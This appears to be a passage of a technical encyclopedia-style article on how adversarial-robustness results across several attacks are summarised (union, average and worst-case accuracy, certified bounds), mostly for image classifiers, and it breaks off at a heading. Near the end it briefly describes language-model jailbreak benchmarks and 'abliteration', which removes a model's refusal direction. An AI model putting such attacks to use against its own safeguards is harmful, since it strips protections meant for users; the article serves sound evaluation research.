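# Worst-case, average and area-under-curve summaries of robustness to several attacks

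## The table of results behind every summary

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model, usually in more than one way, and recording in a table whether it answered correctly for each test input under each attack. Papers and leaderboards mostly reduce that table to a single number, and how they do so can change which defense looks best. Some count an input only if the model answers correctly under every attack, some average over the attacks, some report only the result for the worst attack, and some measure the area under a curve of accuracy against attack strength.

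Most of the work concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The term *adversarial example* comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that a change too small for a person to notice could alter a network's label for a picture. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this to the weighted sums a network computes over thousands of input numbers. Thousands of tiny changes to those numbers, each pushing towards a wrong label, add up to a large change in the output.

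The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examine a standard network for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0% when an attacker can shift every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%.

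### Threat models, budgets and attacks

An attacker who may repaint a picture of a cat can turn it into a picture of a dog, and a classifier should then label it a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a *threat model*, which states what changes the attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. The paper generally advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, since a defender cannot count on keeping its design secret.

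The *budget*, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in that attack's own unit. Four kinds of change are common. An ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") change may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. An ℓ2 change moves the picture a straight-line distance of at most ε, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An ℓ1 change keeps the sum of the absolute pixel changes within ε, so the attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. A rotation attack turns the picture by a limited number of degrees and usually also shifts it by a few pixels.

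These budgets are not measured in a common unit. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) sets ε to 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Although its ε is the largest, the ℓ1 attacker can turn only ten black pixels fully white, while the ℓ∞ attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, a total of about 235 in ℓ1 terms. Rotations are even harder to compare this way, because turning a picture slightly can change many pixel values by a lot while leaving it looking much the same to a person.

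An *attack* is a procedure that searches a threat model for a change that makes the model fail. (Usage varies. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the set of allowed changes the "attack space", keep "attack" for the ideal worst change within it, and call the practical search the "attack procedure".) Most searches follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change most increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and his co-authors takes a single step of size ε in that direction:

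$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Projected gradient descent, the attack most often used, takes many smaller steps and brings the picture back within the budget after each one.

The same searches supply the most durable defense. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. In the 2014 experiments it cut a digit classifier's error on fast-gradient inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

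$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change δ, within the allowed set *S*, that does the most damage. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep that damage low on average over the data.

The formula contains one set *S*, and protection against that set may not carry over to another. A CIFAR-10 model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ changes classified 71.0% of test pictures correctly under ℓ∞ attack but 16.4% under ℓ1 attack. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that current benchmarks cover "dense" changes spread over the whole picture (ℓ2 and ℓ∞) better than "sparse" ones concentrated on a few pixels. Testing a model against an attacker who can choose between attacks therefore requires running several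 and keeping all the results.

### The table

The table has a row for each test input and a column for each attack, and each cell shows whether the model withstood the attack (✓) or failed (✗). The attacks in the columns make up the *attack pool*. Each column also has a fixed budget, so the same attack at two budgets needs two columns. Curves of accuracy against budget, discussed later, are one way to handle many such columns at once. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as failed in every column.

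All the summaries that follow use the same invented example, which has ten inputs, three attacks and three defenses (A, B and C). The attacks could be an ℓ∞ search, an ℓ2 search and a rotation search, but the example doesn't depend on this choice.

| Input | A: attack 1 | A: attack 2 | A: attack 3 | B: attack 1 | B: attack 2 | B: attack 3 | C: attack 1 | C: attack 2 | C: attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
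| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
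| Per-attack accuracy | 90% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Defense A does very well against attacks 1 and 2 and badly against attack 3. Defense B holds on the same five inputs whatever the attack. Defense C scores the same against all three attacks, but the set of inputs on which it holds changes with the attack.

The bottom row gives the *per-attack accuracy*, the share of inputs still classified correctly under one attack at one budget. In symbols, let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if input *i* survives attack *j* and 0 if it fails. With *n* inputs, the accuracy under attack *j* is

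$$\mathrm{acc}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

Every summary compresses the table. Four attacks on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 produce 40,000 marks, which a leaderboard may reduce to one number. Much of the information is already lost in the bottom row, because a column's total does not depend on which inputs have the ticks. If each column of defense C were rearranged so that all its ticks fell on inputs 1 to 6, the bottom row would still read 60%, 60%, 60%. But no attack in the pool would break those six inputs, whereas in the table as printed, attacks 2 and 3 break input 1, and attacks 1 and 2 break input 10. Average accuracy can therefore be computed from the bottom row alone, but computing union accuracy, the share of inputs that survive every attack, requires the individual marks.

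Real tables show the same scatter. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed pool of four attacks, and ran it on dozens of published defenses. On one CIFAR-10 model, the two strongest attacks left nearly equal accuracies of 29.73% and 29.10%. Accuracy fell to 26.93% when a picture counted as lost if any of the four attacks broke it. So at least 2.17% of the test pictures survived the most damaging single attack but fell to another.

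The four AutoAttack columns report attacks that all search one threat model, whereas the columns in Tramèr and Boneh's main results represent different threat models. Merging columns is largely uncontroversial when the attacks search the same set of changes, because an input is broken if any of them breaks it. Merging an ℓ1 column with a rotation column also requires deciding that the attacker of concern could use both.

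### Why measured accuracy is an upper bound

A cross is more trustworthy than a tick, because the attack found an allowed change that makes the model fail, and anyone can check it. A tick means only that one search, at one level of effort, found no such change. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper on attacks that reword text, recommends that researchers report a failed attack together with its search procedure and not present it as evidence of robustness against every allowed change.

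The true accuracy under a threat model is the share of inputs for which no allowed change makes the model fail. A better search can only turn ticks into crosses, if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Measured accuracy on a given set of inputs is therefore never below the true figure, and stronger attacks yield a tighter bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) puts it. Computing the true figure directly is rarely possible. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that for ℓp changes (the family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

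Random testing doesn't help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an adversary searches for it deliberately.

The bound can be very loose. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used three methods to search the same set of changes to an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's inputs, which were rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Accuracy was 62.69% after following the gradient for 200 steps, 20.13% after ten random tries per picture, and 2.80% after trying all 775 combinations on a grid. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, so a gradient search gets stuck at the nearest local maximum.

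The looseness also varies between models, which is a bigger problem for comparing defenses. In the same experiments, the ordinary classifier looked almost twice as robust to rotation under gradient search as one trained against ℓ∞ changes (62.69% to 33.24%), but grid search reversed the order (2.80% to 6.02%).

Training itself can produce this kind of illusion. Tramèr and Boneh attacked an MNIST model that they had trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Two gradient-based ℓ2 attacks left its accuracy at about 78%, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the label the model returns, reduced it to 14.0%. The gradient-based attacks were weaker because the network's first layer had learned to filter out most pixel values below 0.3. Nearly all the background pixels in MNIST are 0, so changing one slightly has almost no effect on the output, and the gradient there is close to zero. An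 ℓ2 attack may raise a pixel well past 0.3, where the model does react, but a search starting from 0 has no useful gradient to lead it there. Researchers use the term *gradient masking* for cases like this, where harmful changes still exist but the usual gradient search can't find them.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. One MNIST defense fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell much less, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The new figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but they are tighter than the original ones.

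Scionis and colleagues observe that a strong defense and a weak attack look the same from the number alone. The marks in the running example are true by stipulation, so this problem does not arise there. In a real table, a figure like A's 90% under attack 1 would be a reason to check whether attack 1 is too weak.

Some methods can prove that no allowed change will make a model misclassify particular inputs, which gives a lower bound on its true accuracy. Occasionally this bound is close to the measured accuracy. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's collection, the lower bound was 93.32% and the measured accuracy was 93.96%, so the true value on those test images lies between the two. Such proofs often require a network designed for them, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that defenses without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness.

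## Worst case per input: accuracy against the union of attacks

An input counts towards union accuracy only if its row in the table has a tick in every column. With *s*ᵢⱼ as before and *k* attacks in the pool,

$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij}$$

The name refers to sets of changes. Each threat model allows one set, and an attacker who is free to use any of them chooses from the union of the sets. Tramèr and Boneh start from a model's error rate on one set *S*, which is the probability that some change in *S* makes the model *f* get a randomly drawn input wrong:

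$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in S}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x+r)\neq y\}\Big]$$

For several sets they define two error rates, one over the union and one averaged:

$$R^{\max}=R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_k),\qquad R^{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(f;S_j)$$

Union accuracy is an empirical estimate of 1 − *R*ᵐᵃˣ. Like any accuracy measured by running attacks, it can overestimate but not underestimate the true robust accuracy on the inputs tested.

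Tramèr and Boneh grant that the average shows most clearly how robustness to one kind of change trades off against robustness to another. For security they prefer the union, because it gives the error rate against an adversary who picks the worst change for each input. Someone trying to get forbidden pictures past a filter needs only one change that works on each picture, and can rotate the first and add pixel noise to the second. (The definition does not cover an attacker who does both to the same picture.)

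Union accuracy takes the minimum along each row and then averages. Reversing the order, by averaging each column and then taking the lowest average, gives worst-single-attack accuracy, which describes an attacker who commits to one attack for the whole test set. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input version as strictly more useful, though they add that the two figures are often very close in practice. They want to avoid inconclusive comparisons, where defense A does better under attack X, defense B does better under attack Y, and one of the attacks may be weak. A worst case over both attacks settles which defense is stronger. They restrict this advice to defenses tested under the same threat model.

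Research on several kinds of change at once avoids that restriction by defining the threat model as their union. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that trade-offs between individual threat models are hard to compare, whereas accuracy on the union is a single measure that all the training methods in their study are meant to improve. They ran four ℓ∞ attacks, eight ℓ2 attacks and three ℓ1 attacks on 1,000 test pictures, repeating most of the attacks from ten random starting points, and counted a picture as lost if any run broke it. Their summary gives one accuracy per norm (a way of measuring the size of a change, such as ℓ1 or ℓ2), so each of these is already accuracy against a union of attacks. Grouping the attacks this way doesn't change the final figure, since a picture survives overall exactly when it survives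 every run.

### What the per-attack accuracies reveal

Write *e*ⱼ = 1 − accⱼ for the error rate under attack *j*. The inputs lost to the pool include everything lost to the most damaging attack, so the union error is at least the largest *e*ⱼ. It is at most the sum of the *e*ⱼ, a value it reaches only when no two attacks break the same input. In terms of accuracy,

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j\Big)\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min_j\,\mathrm{acc}_j$$

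These bounds can be far apart. For example, a model might classify 70 of 100 inputs correctly under each of three attacks. If all three attacks break the same 30 inputs, union accuracy is 70%. If they break three non-overlapping groups of 30, only 10 inputs are still classified correctly, so union accuracy is 10%. If the failures were statistically independent, it would be 0.7³, or 34.3%.

For two attacks, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) expresses the union error as the exact sum of the error rate under the more damaging attack and the share of inputs classified correctly under that attack but misclassified under the other. The first term requires only each attack's overall error rate, while the second requires the results of both attacks on each input.

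Accuracies under individual attacks constrain union accuracy only loosely, as two models from Maini and colleagues show. Their MNIST model had 51.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 61.9% under ℓ2 and 52.6% under ℓ1. Their CIFAR-10 model had 48.0%, 64.3% and 53.0%. From these figures alone, union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 51.0% for the MNIST model and from 0% to 48.0% for the CIFAR-10 model. If failures under the three attacks were independent, both would be near 16%. Measured union accuracy was 42.1% for the MNIST model and 47.0% for the CIFAR-10 model, even though the CIFAR-10 model had the lower maximum.

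Both values are well above what independence predicts, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest a reason. On CIFAR-10, their model trained on the worse of an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack for each picture had an average accuracy of 64.1% and a union accuracy of 61.1%. A picture that survives exactly one of two attacks adds half a point to the average and nothing to the union, so the gap of 3.0 percentage points means that 6.0% of the pictures survived exactly one attack, while 61.1% survived both and 32.9% survived neither. Tramèr and Boneh take such results as a hint that some pictures are inherently easier to classify robustly, whatever the kind of change. If so, different attacks will tend to succeed on the same hard pictures, and union accuracy will tend to be close to its ceiling. It is not always close, since the MNIST model above has a union accuracy almost nine points below its ceiling.

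Maini and colleagues had this problem when they compared their models with B-ABS, an earlier MNIST defense by another group. They took its results from the original paper, which reported accuracies of 77%, 39% and 82% against three kinds of change. From these figures, accuracy against the union could be anywhere from zero to 39%, so they entered 39%. This favored B-ABS, as did the original test's smaller ℓ2 budget, but their own best MNIST model still did better, at 58.4%. If it had scored 30%, the comparison would have been inconclusive.

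Evaluators therefore have to keep their per-input results if others are to build on their work. Storing one bit for each of 10,000 pictures under each of fifteen attacks takes less than 20 kilobytes.

### The running example

Defense A survives both attacks 1 and 2 on inputs 1 to 8, but survives attack 3 only on inputs 9 and 10. It never survives all three attacks on the same input, so its union accuracy is 0%. Defense B survives all three on inputs 1 to 5 and scores 50%. Defense C survives all three on inputs 5 and 6 and scores 20%.

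| Defense | Per-attack accuracies | Lowest possible union | Highest possible union | If failures were independent | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 80%, 20% | 0% | 20% | 14.4% | 0% |
| B | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| C | 60%, 60%, 60% | 0% | 60% | 21.6% | 20% |

C is more accurate than B under each of the three attacks, but its accuracy against their union is 30 points lower. Union accuracy depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same inputs. B fails on the same inputs under all three, so its union accuracy is the same as its accuracy under any one of them. C's failures are spread out, so each added attack causes errors on inputs that C got right under the previous ones.

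A repair therefore raises union accuracy only if the input then survives every attack. Making input 1 survive attack 3 under defense A would add ten points, because that is the row's only cross. Making input 10 survive attack 1 would add nothing, because attack 2 also breaks it. Similarly, defense C could lose every tick outside inputs 5 and 6, dropping its accuracy against each attack from 60% to 20%, with no effect on its union accuracy. Those ticks give no protection against an attacker who has all three attacks, though four of them do protect against one who has only attack 1.

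A classifier that gives every picture the same label fails on the same pictures under every attack, because no change to a picture affects its answer. With two equally common classes, its union accuracy is 50%. Tramèr and Boneh show that no classifier can do better against a particular pair of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers on a simple two-class task that Tsipras and colleagues devised. They prove the limit for the average error, and it also holds for the union error, which is never smaller than the average.

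### Changing the attack pool

Adding a second copy of attack 1 to the pool does not change union accuracy if the attack gives the same result each time. Neither does adding an attack that breaks only inputs the others already break. This is useful because near-copies are common. For example, the Basic Iterative Method differs from projected gradient descent only in lacking a random first step, and Carlini and colleagues advise against running both in place of two different approaches. Adding such attacks cannot distort the score, but it can make the test look more thorough than it was.

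Any other addition can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. If the score drops when the new attack searches a threat model that the pool already covered, the lower figure is a tighter bound. If the attack brings in a new threat model, the earlier figure may have been quite accurate for the narrower set of changes.

Scionis and colleagues consider one threat model at a time. Each attack in their pool searches for the smallest change that fools the model, and for each input they keep the smallest change that any attack found. The union accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs whose smallest known change exceeds ε. They call the curve of union accuracy against ε the *attack frontier* and define it relative to the pool. Allowing an ensemble of attacks more queries (passes through the model) tightens its estimate of robustness, but an attack outside the pool could still lower the frontier.

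*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses new threat models. In one of its CIFAR-10 experiments, the defender first knows only about ℓ∞ attacks, then learns in turn of StAdv (small warps of the picture), ReColor (shifts in its colours) and ℓ2 attacks. The paper reports union accuracy both over the attacks known so far and over all four. For the same model, the second figure can never be higher than the first, and labelling them separately keeps readers from blaming the defense for a drop caused by counting more attacks.

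One overpowering attack makes the score useless for comparing defenses. If the running example included a fourth attack that broke every input, A, B and C would all score 0%. Raising a budget far enough has much the same effect. As Carlini and colleagues point out, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5, half the range of a pixel, can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. With that attack in the pool, even the best and worst defenses would have similarly low scores.

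Ordinary changes in budget also matter, because the same attack at a new budget counts as a different attack in the pool. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, tested a training method that discourages correlations between a network's weights. On CIFAR-10, the method reached a union accuracy of 59.9% with budgets of 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, but 37.5% with budgets of 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The models were trained by the same method on the same data, with the same network design and the same three norms. Union accuracies from different pools are therefore not comparable, even when papers report them under the same heading, "Union".

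### Certified union accuracy

*Certified union accuracy* is the share of inputs for which a verification program proves that the model answers correctly under every change in all of the sets. Jiang and colleagues use it as their main measure for networks trained to resist perturbations bounded in several norms.

The simplest way to obtain such a proof is interval bound propagation. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each pixel that cover all the allowed versions of a picture, then calculates, layer by layer, limits for the value of each unit in the network. If the lower limit for the correct class's score is above the upper limit for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer. The range between these limits is usually wider than the range of values that can occur, so the proof may fail on an input that no attack could break. More precise verifiers, such as the one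 Jiang and colleagues used for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, narrow this gap.

As with a single threat model, the certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true accuracy and the measured accuracy is an upper bound. Another attack within a covered threat model cannot lower the certified accuracy, because the proof already covers every change in the set. A better verifier can raise it, and adding a threat model can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Jiang and colleagues chose their budgets so that none of the three sets lies inside another, because a set inside another would add nothing to the union.

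On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1, their network trained for ℓ2 guarantees had certified accuracies of 56.5% for ℓ2 and 75.8% for ℓ1. It had 0.0% for ℓ∞, so its certified union accuracy was also zero. A network trained for ℓ∞ guarantees reached 36.3% for ℓ∞ but only 3.5% on the union. Their best multi-norm network scored between 30.2% and 34.8% on the three norms and 29.3% on the union, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 40.2% compared with 51.8% for the ℓ∞ network.

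Part of their method tries to increase overlap. For training pictures already certified for one norm, it pushes the network's safety margins for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes to be more alike, so that a picture certified for one is more likely to be certified for the other. Adding this step raised certified union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.8 points. Overlap also differed between two versions of the method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Both had a lowest per-norm accuracy of 18.2%, but their union accuracies were 18.2% and 16.6%.

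Carlini and colleagues stress that these guarantees are proved for specific inputs and don't extend to inputs outside the test set. The proofs also become impractical for large networks. Jiang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences by sentiment. Full certification was infeasible, so they used two attacks that replace words instead. The model kept 28.4% accuracy under one and 17.6% under the other. They report these results separately, so a reader can conclude only that accuracy against both attacks together was at most 17.6%.

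### Union accuracy as a headline figure

Papers on multi-norm training now routinely report union accuracy first. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports its gains in union accuracy in the abstract. Its defense is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to one of several specialized sub-networks at certain layers. The table shows Zhang and Wang's results and those of Jin and colleagues, with accuracies in percent.

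| Work | Data | Budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.6 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Jin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 37.5 |
| Zhang and Wang | CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 19.71 | 36.48 | 28.40 | 18.23 |
| Zhang and Wang | ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2.0, 75 | 41.96 | 54.34 | 67.62 | 39.65 |

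CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 each have 100 classes, and the ImageNet pictures are much larger, so the last column can't be used to rank the defenses. It does show how close union accuracy can come to its ceiling, the lowest accuracy in the other columns. The two are equal in the first row, so, up to rounding, every picture classified correctly under the ℓ1 attacks was also classified correctly under the others. In Zhang and Wang's rows, union accuracy is 1.5 and 2.3 points below the ceiling.

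Gaps of that size matter because the claimed improvements are also small. Zhang and Wang report gains over the best earlier method of 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100. Jin and colleagues improve on the method they extend by 0.8 and 0.4 points. Someone who estimated union accuracy from the lowest column could easily rank two such methods in the wrong order.

The choice of attacks in the pool can matter just as much. Zhang and Wang computed their union accuracies with AutoAttack. In a separate experiment, they designed an ℓ∞ attack against their own architecture that steers the router towards the expert specialized in ℓ1 changes and makes that expert fail. Accuracy under this attack was 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100, both below the headline union accuracy. If these figures describe the whole model at the same ℓ∞ budget, adding the attack to the pool would cap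 the model's CIFAR-100 score at 14.58%, below the 15.86% and 15.21% of the two methods they compared it with. Showing that the ranking reverses would also require testing those two methods against attacks designed for them.

Papers that use union accuracy as their main measure do not use it for everything. Jiang and colleagues average accuracy over geometric changes such as rotation, shearing and scaling. Their ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network had certified accuracies of 36.6%, 0.0% and 0.0% in three such tests. They report the average, 12.2%, whereas the union accuracy over the same tests would be zero.

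## Average accuracy over attacks

The 12.2% that Jiang and colleagues report for geometric changes is an *average accuracy*, the sum of the per-attack accuracies divided by the number of attacks. In the notation used so far,

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{acc}_j = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the share of ticks in the whole table. Out of 30 marks, defense A has 19 ticks, B has 15 and C has 18, so their averages are 63.3%, 50% and 60%. Each tick adds 3.3 points, regardless of its position in the table. If A also withstood attack 1 on input 10, its average would rise by 3.3 points, but its union accuracy would not change.

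An evaluator who cares more about some attacks than others can give attack *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$\bar{A}_w = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathrm{acc}_j$$

Equal weights give the plain average, which estimates 1 − *R*ᵃᵛᵍ in the notation of Tramèr and Boneh. If attack 3 has a weight of 40% and the other two have 30% each, A's average drops to 59%. B and C stay at 50% and 60% under any weights, because each has the same accuracy against all three attacks.

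### An attacker who draws at random

Suppose someone picks a test input at random and then, in a separate draw, picks attack *j* with probability *w*ⱼ. The chance that the model answers correctly is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,s_{ij} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\mathrm{acc}_j$$

which is the weighted average. The weights are therefore attack frequencies, and equal weights describe an attacker who rolls a fair die. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, define expected error in this way for a defender who knows how often the attacker uses each attack.

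The result depends on the second draw being independent of the input. Suppose an attacker facing defense C uses attack 1 on inputs 6, 7, 8 and 10, attack 2 on inputs 2, 5 and 9, and attack 3 on inputs 1, 3 and 4. The attack frequencies are 40%, 30% and 30%, and C's average accuracy with those weights is 60%. But C classifies only inputs 5 and 6 correctly, so its actual accuracy is 20%, the same as its union accuracy. The frequency of each attack is not enough to determine accuracy if the attacker chooses the attack based on the input.

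The draw must also be independent of the model. An attacker who knows which defense is running would use attack 3 against A every time, so A's accuracy would be 20% regardless of the evaluator's weights.

### Compensation

A beats B by 40 points under attack 1 and by 30 under attack 2, but loses by 30 under attack 3. The net gain of 40 points, divided by three, puts A 13.3 points ahead on average. A's strength against two attacks offsets its collapse against the third, and the weights given to the attacks determine by how much. Inputs that at least one attack breaks contribute all of A's average, 40 of C's 60 points, and none of B's.

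*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) shows the same exchange in trained models. It tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, StAdv (small warps) and ReColor (colour shifts). The table gives accuracies in percent for four of these classifiers, with plain averages calculated from its columns.

| Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
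| ReColor | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 37.2 | 4.0 |
| All four, mean loss | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 14.7 |
| All four, largest loss | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 40.0 | 21.4 |

Most of the ReColor model's average comes from the one attack it trained on. The paper's own average excludes the threat model that a classifier trained against, which lowers the ReColor model's average to 3.1%. This keeps a classifier from raising its average by doing well only on its training attack, but it also means that models with different training are averaged over different sets of attacks.

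The last two models trained on all four attacks. One minimized the mean of the four losses on each picture, and the other minimized the largest. The first is 19.7 points worse than the second under StAdv but 14.2, 9.1 and 1.0 points better under the other three attacks, so its average is slightly higher. Sometimes the gains and losses almost cancel. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, training on the mean loss, on the largest loss and on one randomly chosen attack per batch gave averages between 54.2% and 54.5%, while union accuracies ranged from 30.4% to 37.4%.

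Averages of attack success rates, the usual measure for language models, have the same property. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) on 50 harmful requests. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the eight success rates average 47%, as judged by another language model. But one of the eight, which rewords the request persuasively in five ways and keeps the highest-scoring response, succeeded on all 50 requests.

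Defenses vary widely in how much they gain from compensation. *INSEP* (2026) studies "abliteration", an attack that removes a language model's tendency to refuse by deleting the internal direction associated with refusal. The paper's main score combines safety with usability and retained knowledge, and averages the harm over several attacks. Because a real adversary would pick the attack that works best against the given defense, an appendix recomputes the score using the worst harm instead of the mean. This lowers the score of the paper's own defense by 7% and that of a competing defense, LAT, by 58%.

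### Changing the pool

Adding an attack with accuracy *a* to a pool of *k* attacks changes the plain average to

$$\bar{A}' = \bar{A} + \frac{a-\bar{A}}{k+1}$$

Adding an attack to the pool raises average accuracy whenever the new attack does less damage than the existing ones do on average. It can only lower union accuracy or leave it unchanged.

A model with 80% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another has an average of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the first attack, each also leaving 80%, raises the average to 65%, although neither the model nor the danger it faces has changed. The average rises because the copies increase the first attack's total weight from one half to three quarters. Copies can also change a ranking. In the running example, two more copies of attack 3 would lower A's average to 46% and move A from first place to last.

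Adding a weak attack raises every model's average. If a fourth attack left all three defenses with 95% accuracy, their averages would be 71.3%, 61.3% and 68.8%, and A's lead over B would shrink from 13.3 points to 10. An impossible attack, one that breaks every input, lowers all averages by the same proportion. Adding one to the original three attacks would reduce each average by a quarter, to 47.5% for A, 37.5% for B and 45% for C. The ranking would stay the same, but union accuracy would be zero for all three.

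These effects are large in published results. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* tests a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ2 changes on twelve attacks. The model's average accuracy over ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor is 33.5%. Adding the other eight attacks, which include simulated snow, wood-grain patterns and a "glitch" effect, raises it to 44.3%. The glitch attack alone accounts for over three points of that increase, since the model still classifies 80.3% of pictures correctly under it, compared with 91.1% without an attack. The average for a model trained against ℓ∞ changes rises less, from 43.2% to 48.7%, so its lead over the ℓ2 model falls from 9.8 points to 4.4. Union accuracy over all twelve attacks is 0.1% for the ℓ2 model and 1.3% for the ℓ∞ model.

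For language models, the weakest possible attack is to send the harmful request unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues tested this as a baseline and left it out of their averages. The mean success rate over three models and eight jailbreaks was 26.8%, measured with the same judge as before. Counting the baseline as a ninth attack would lower the mean to 24.7% and make the models look slightly safer, so a reported average has to state which attacks it includes.

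### Sharing weight among near-copies

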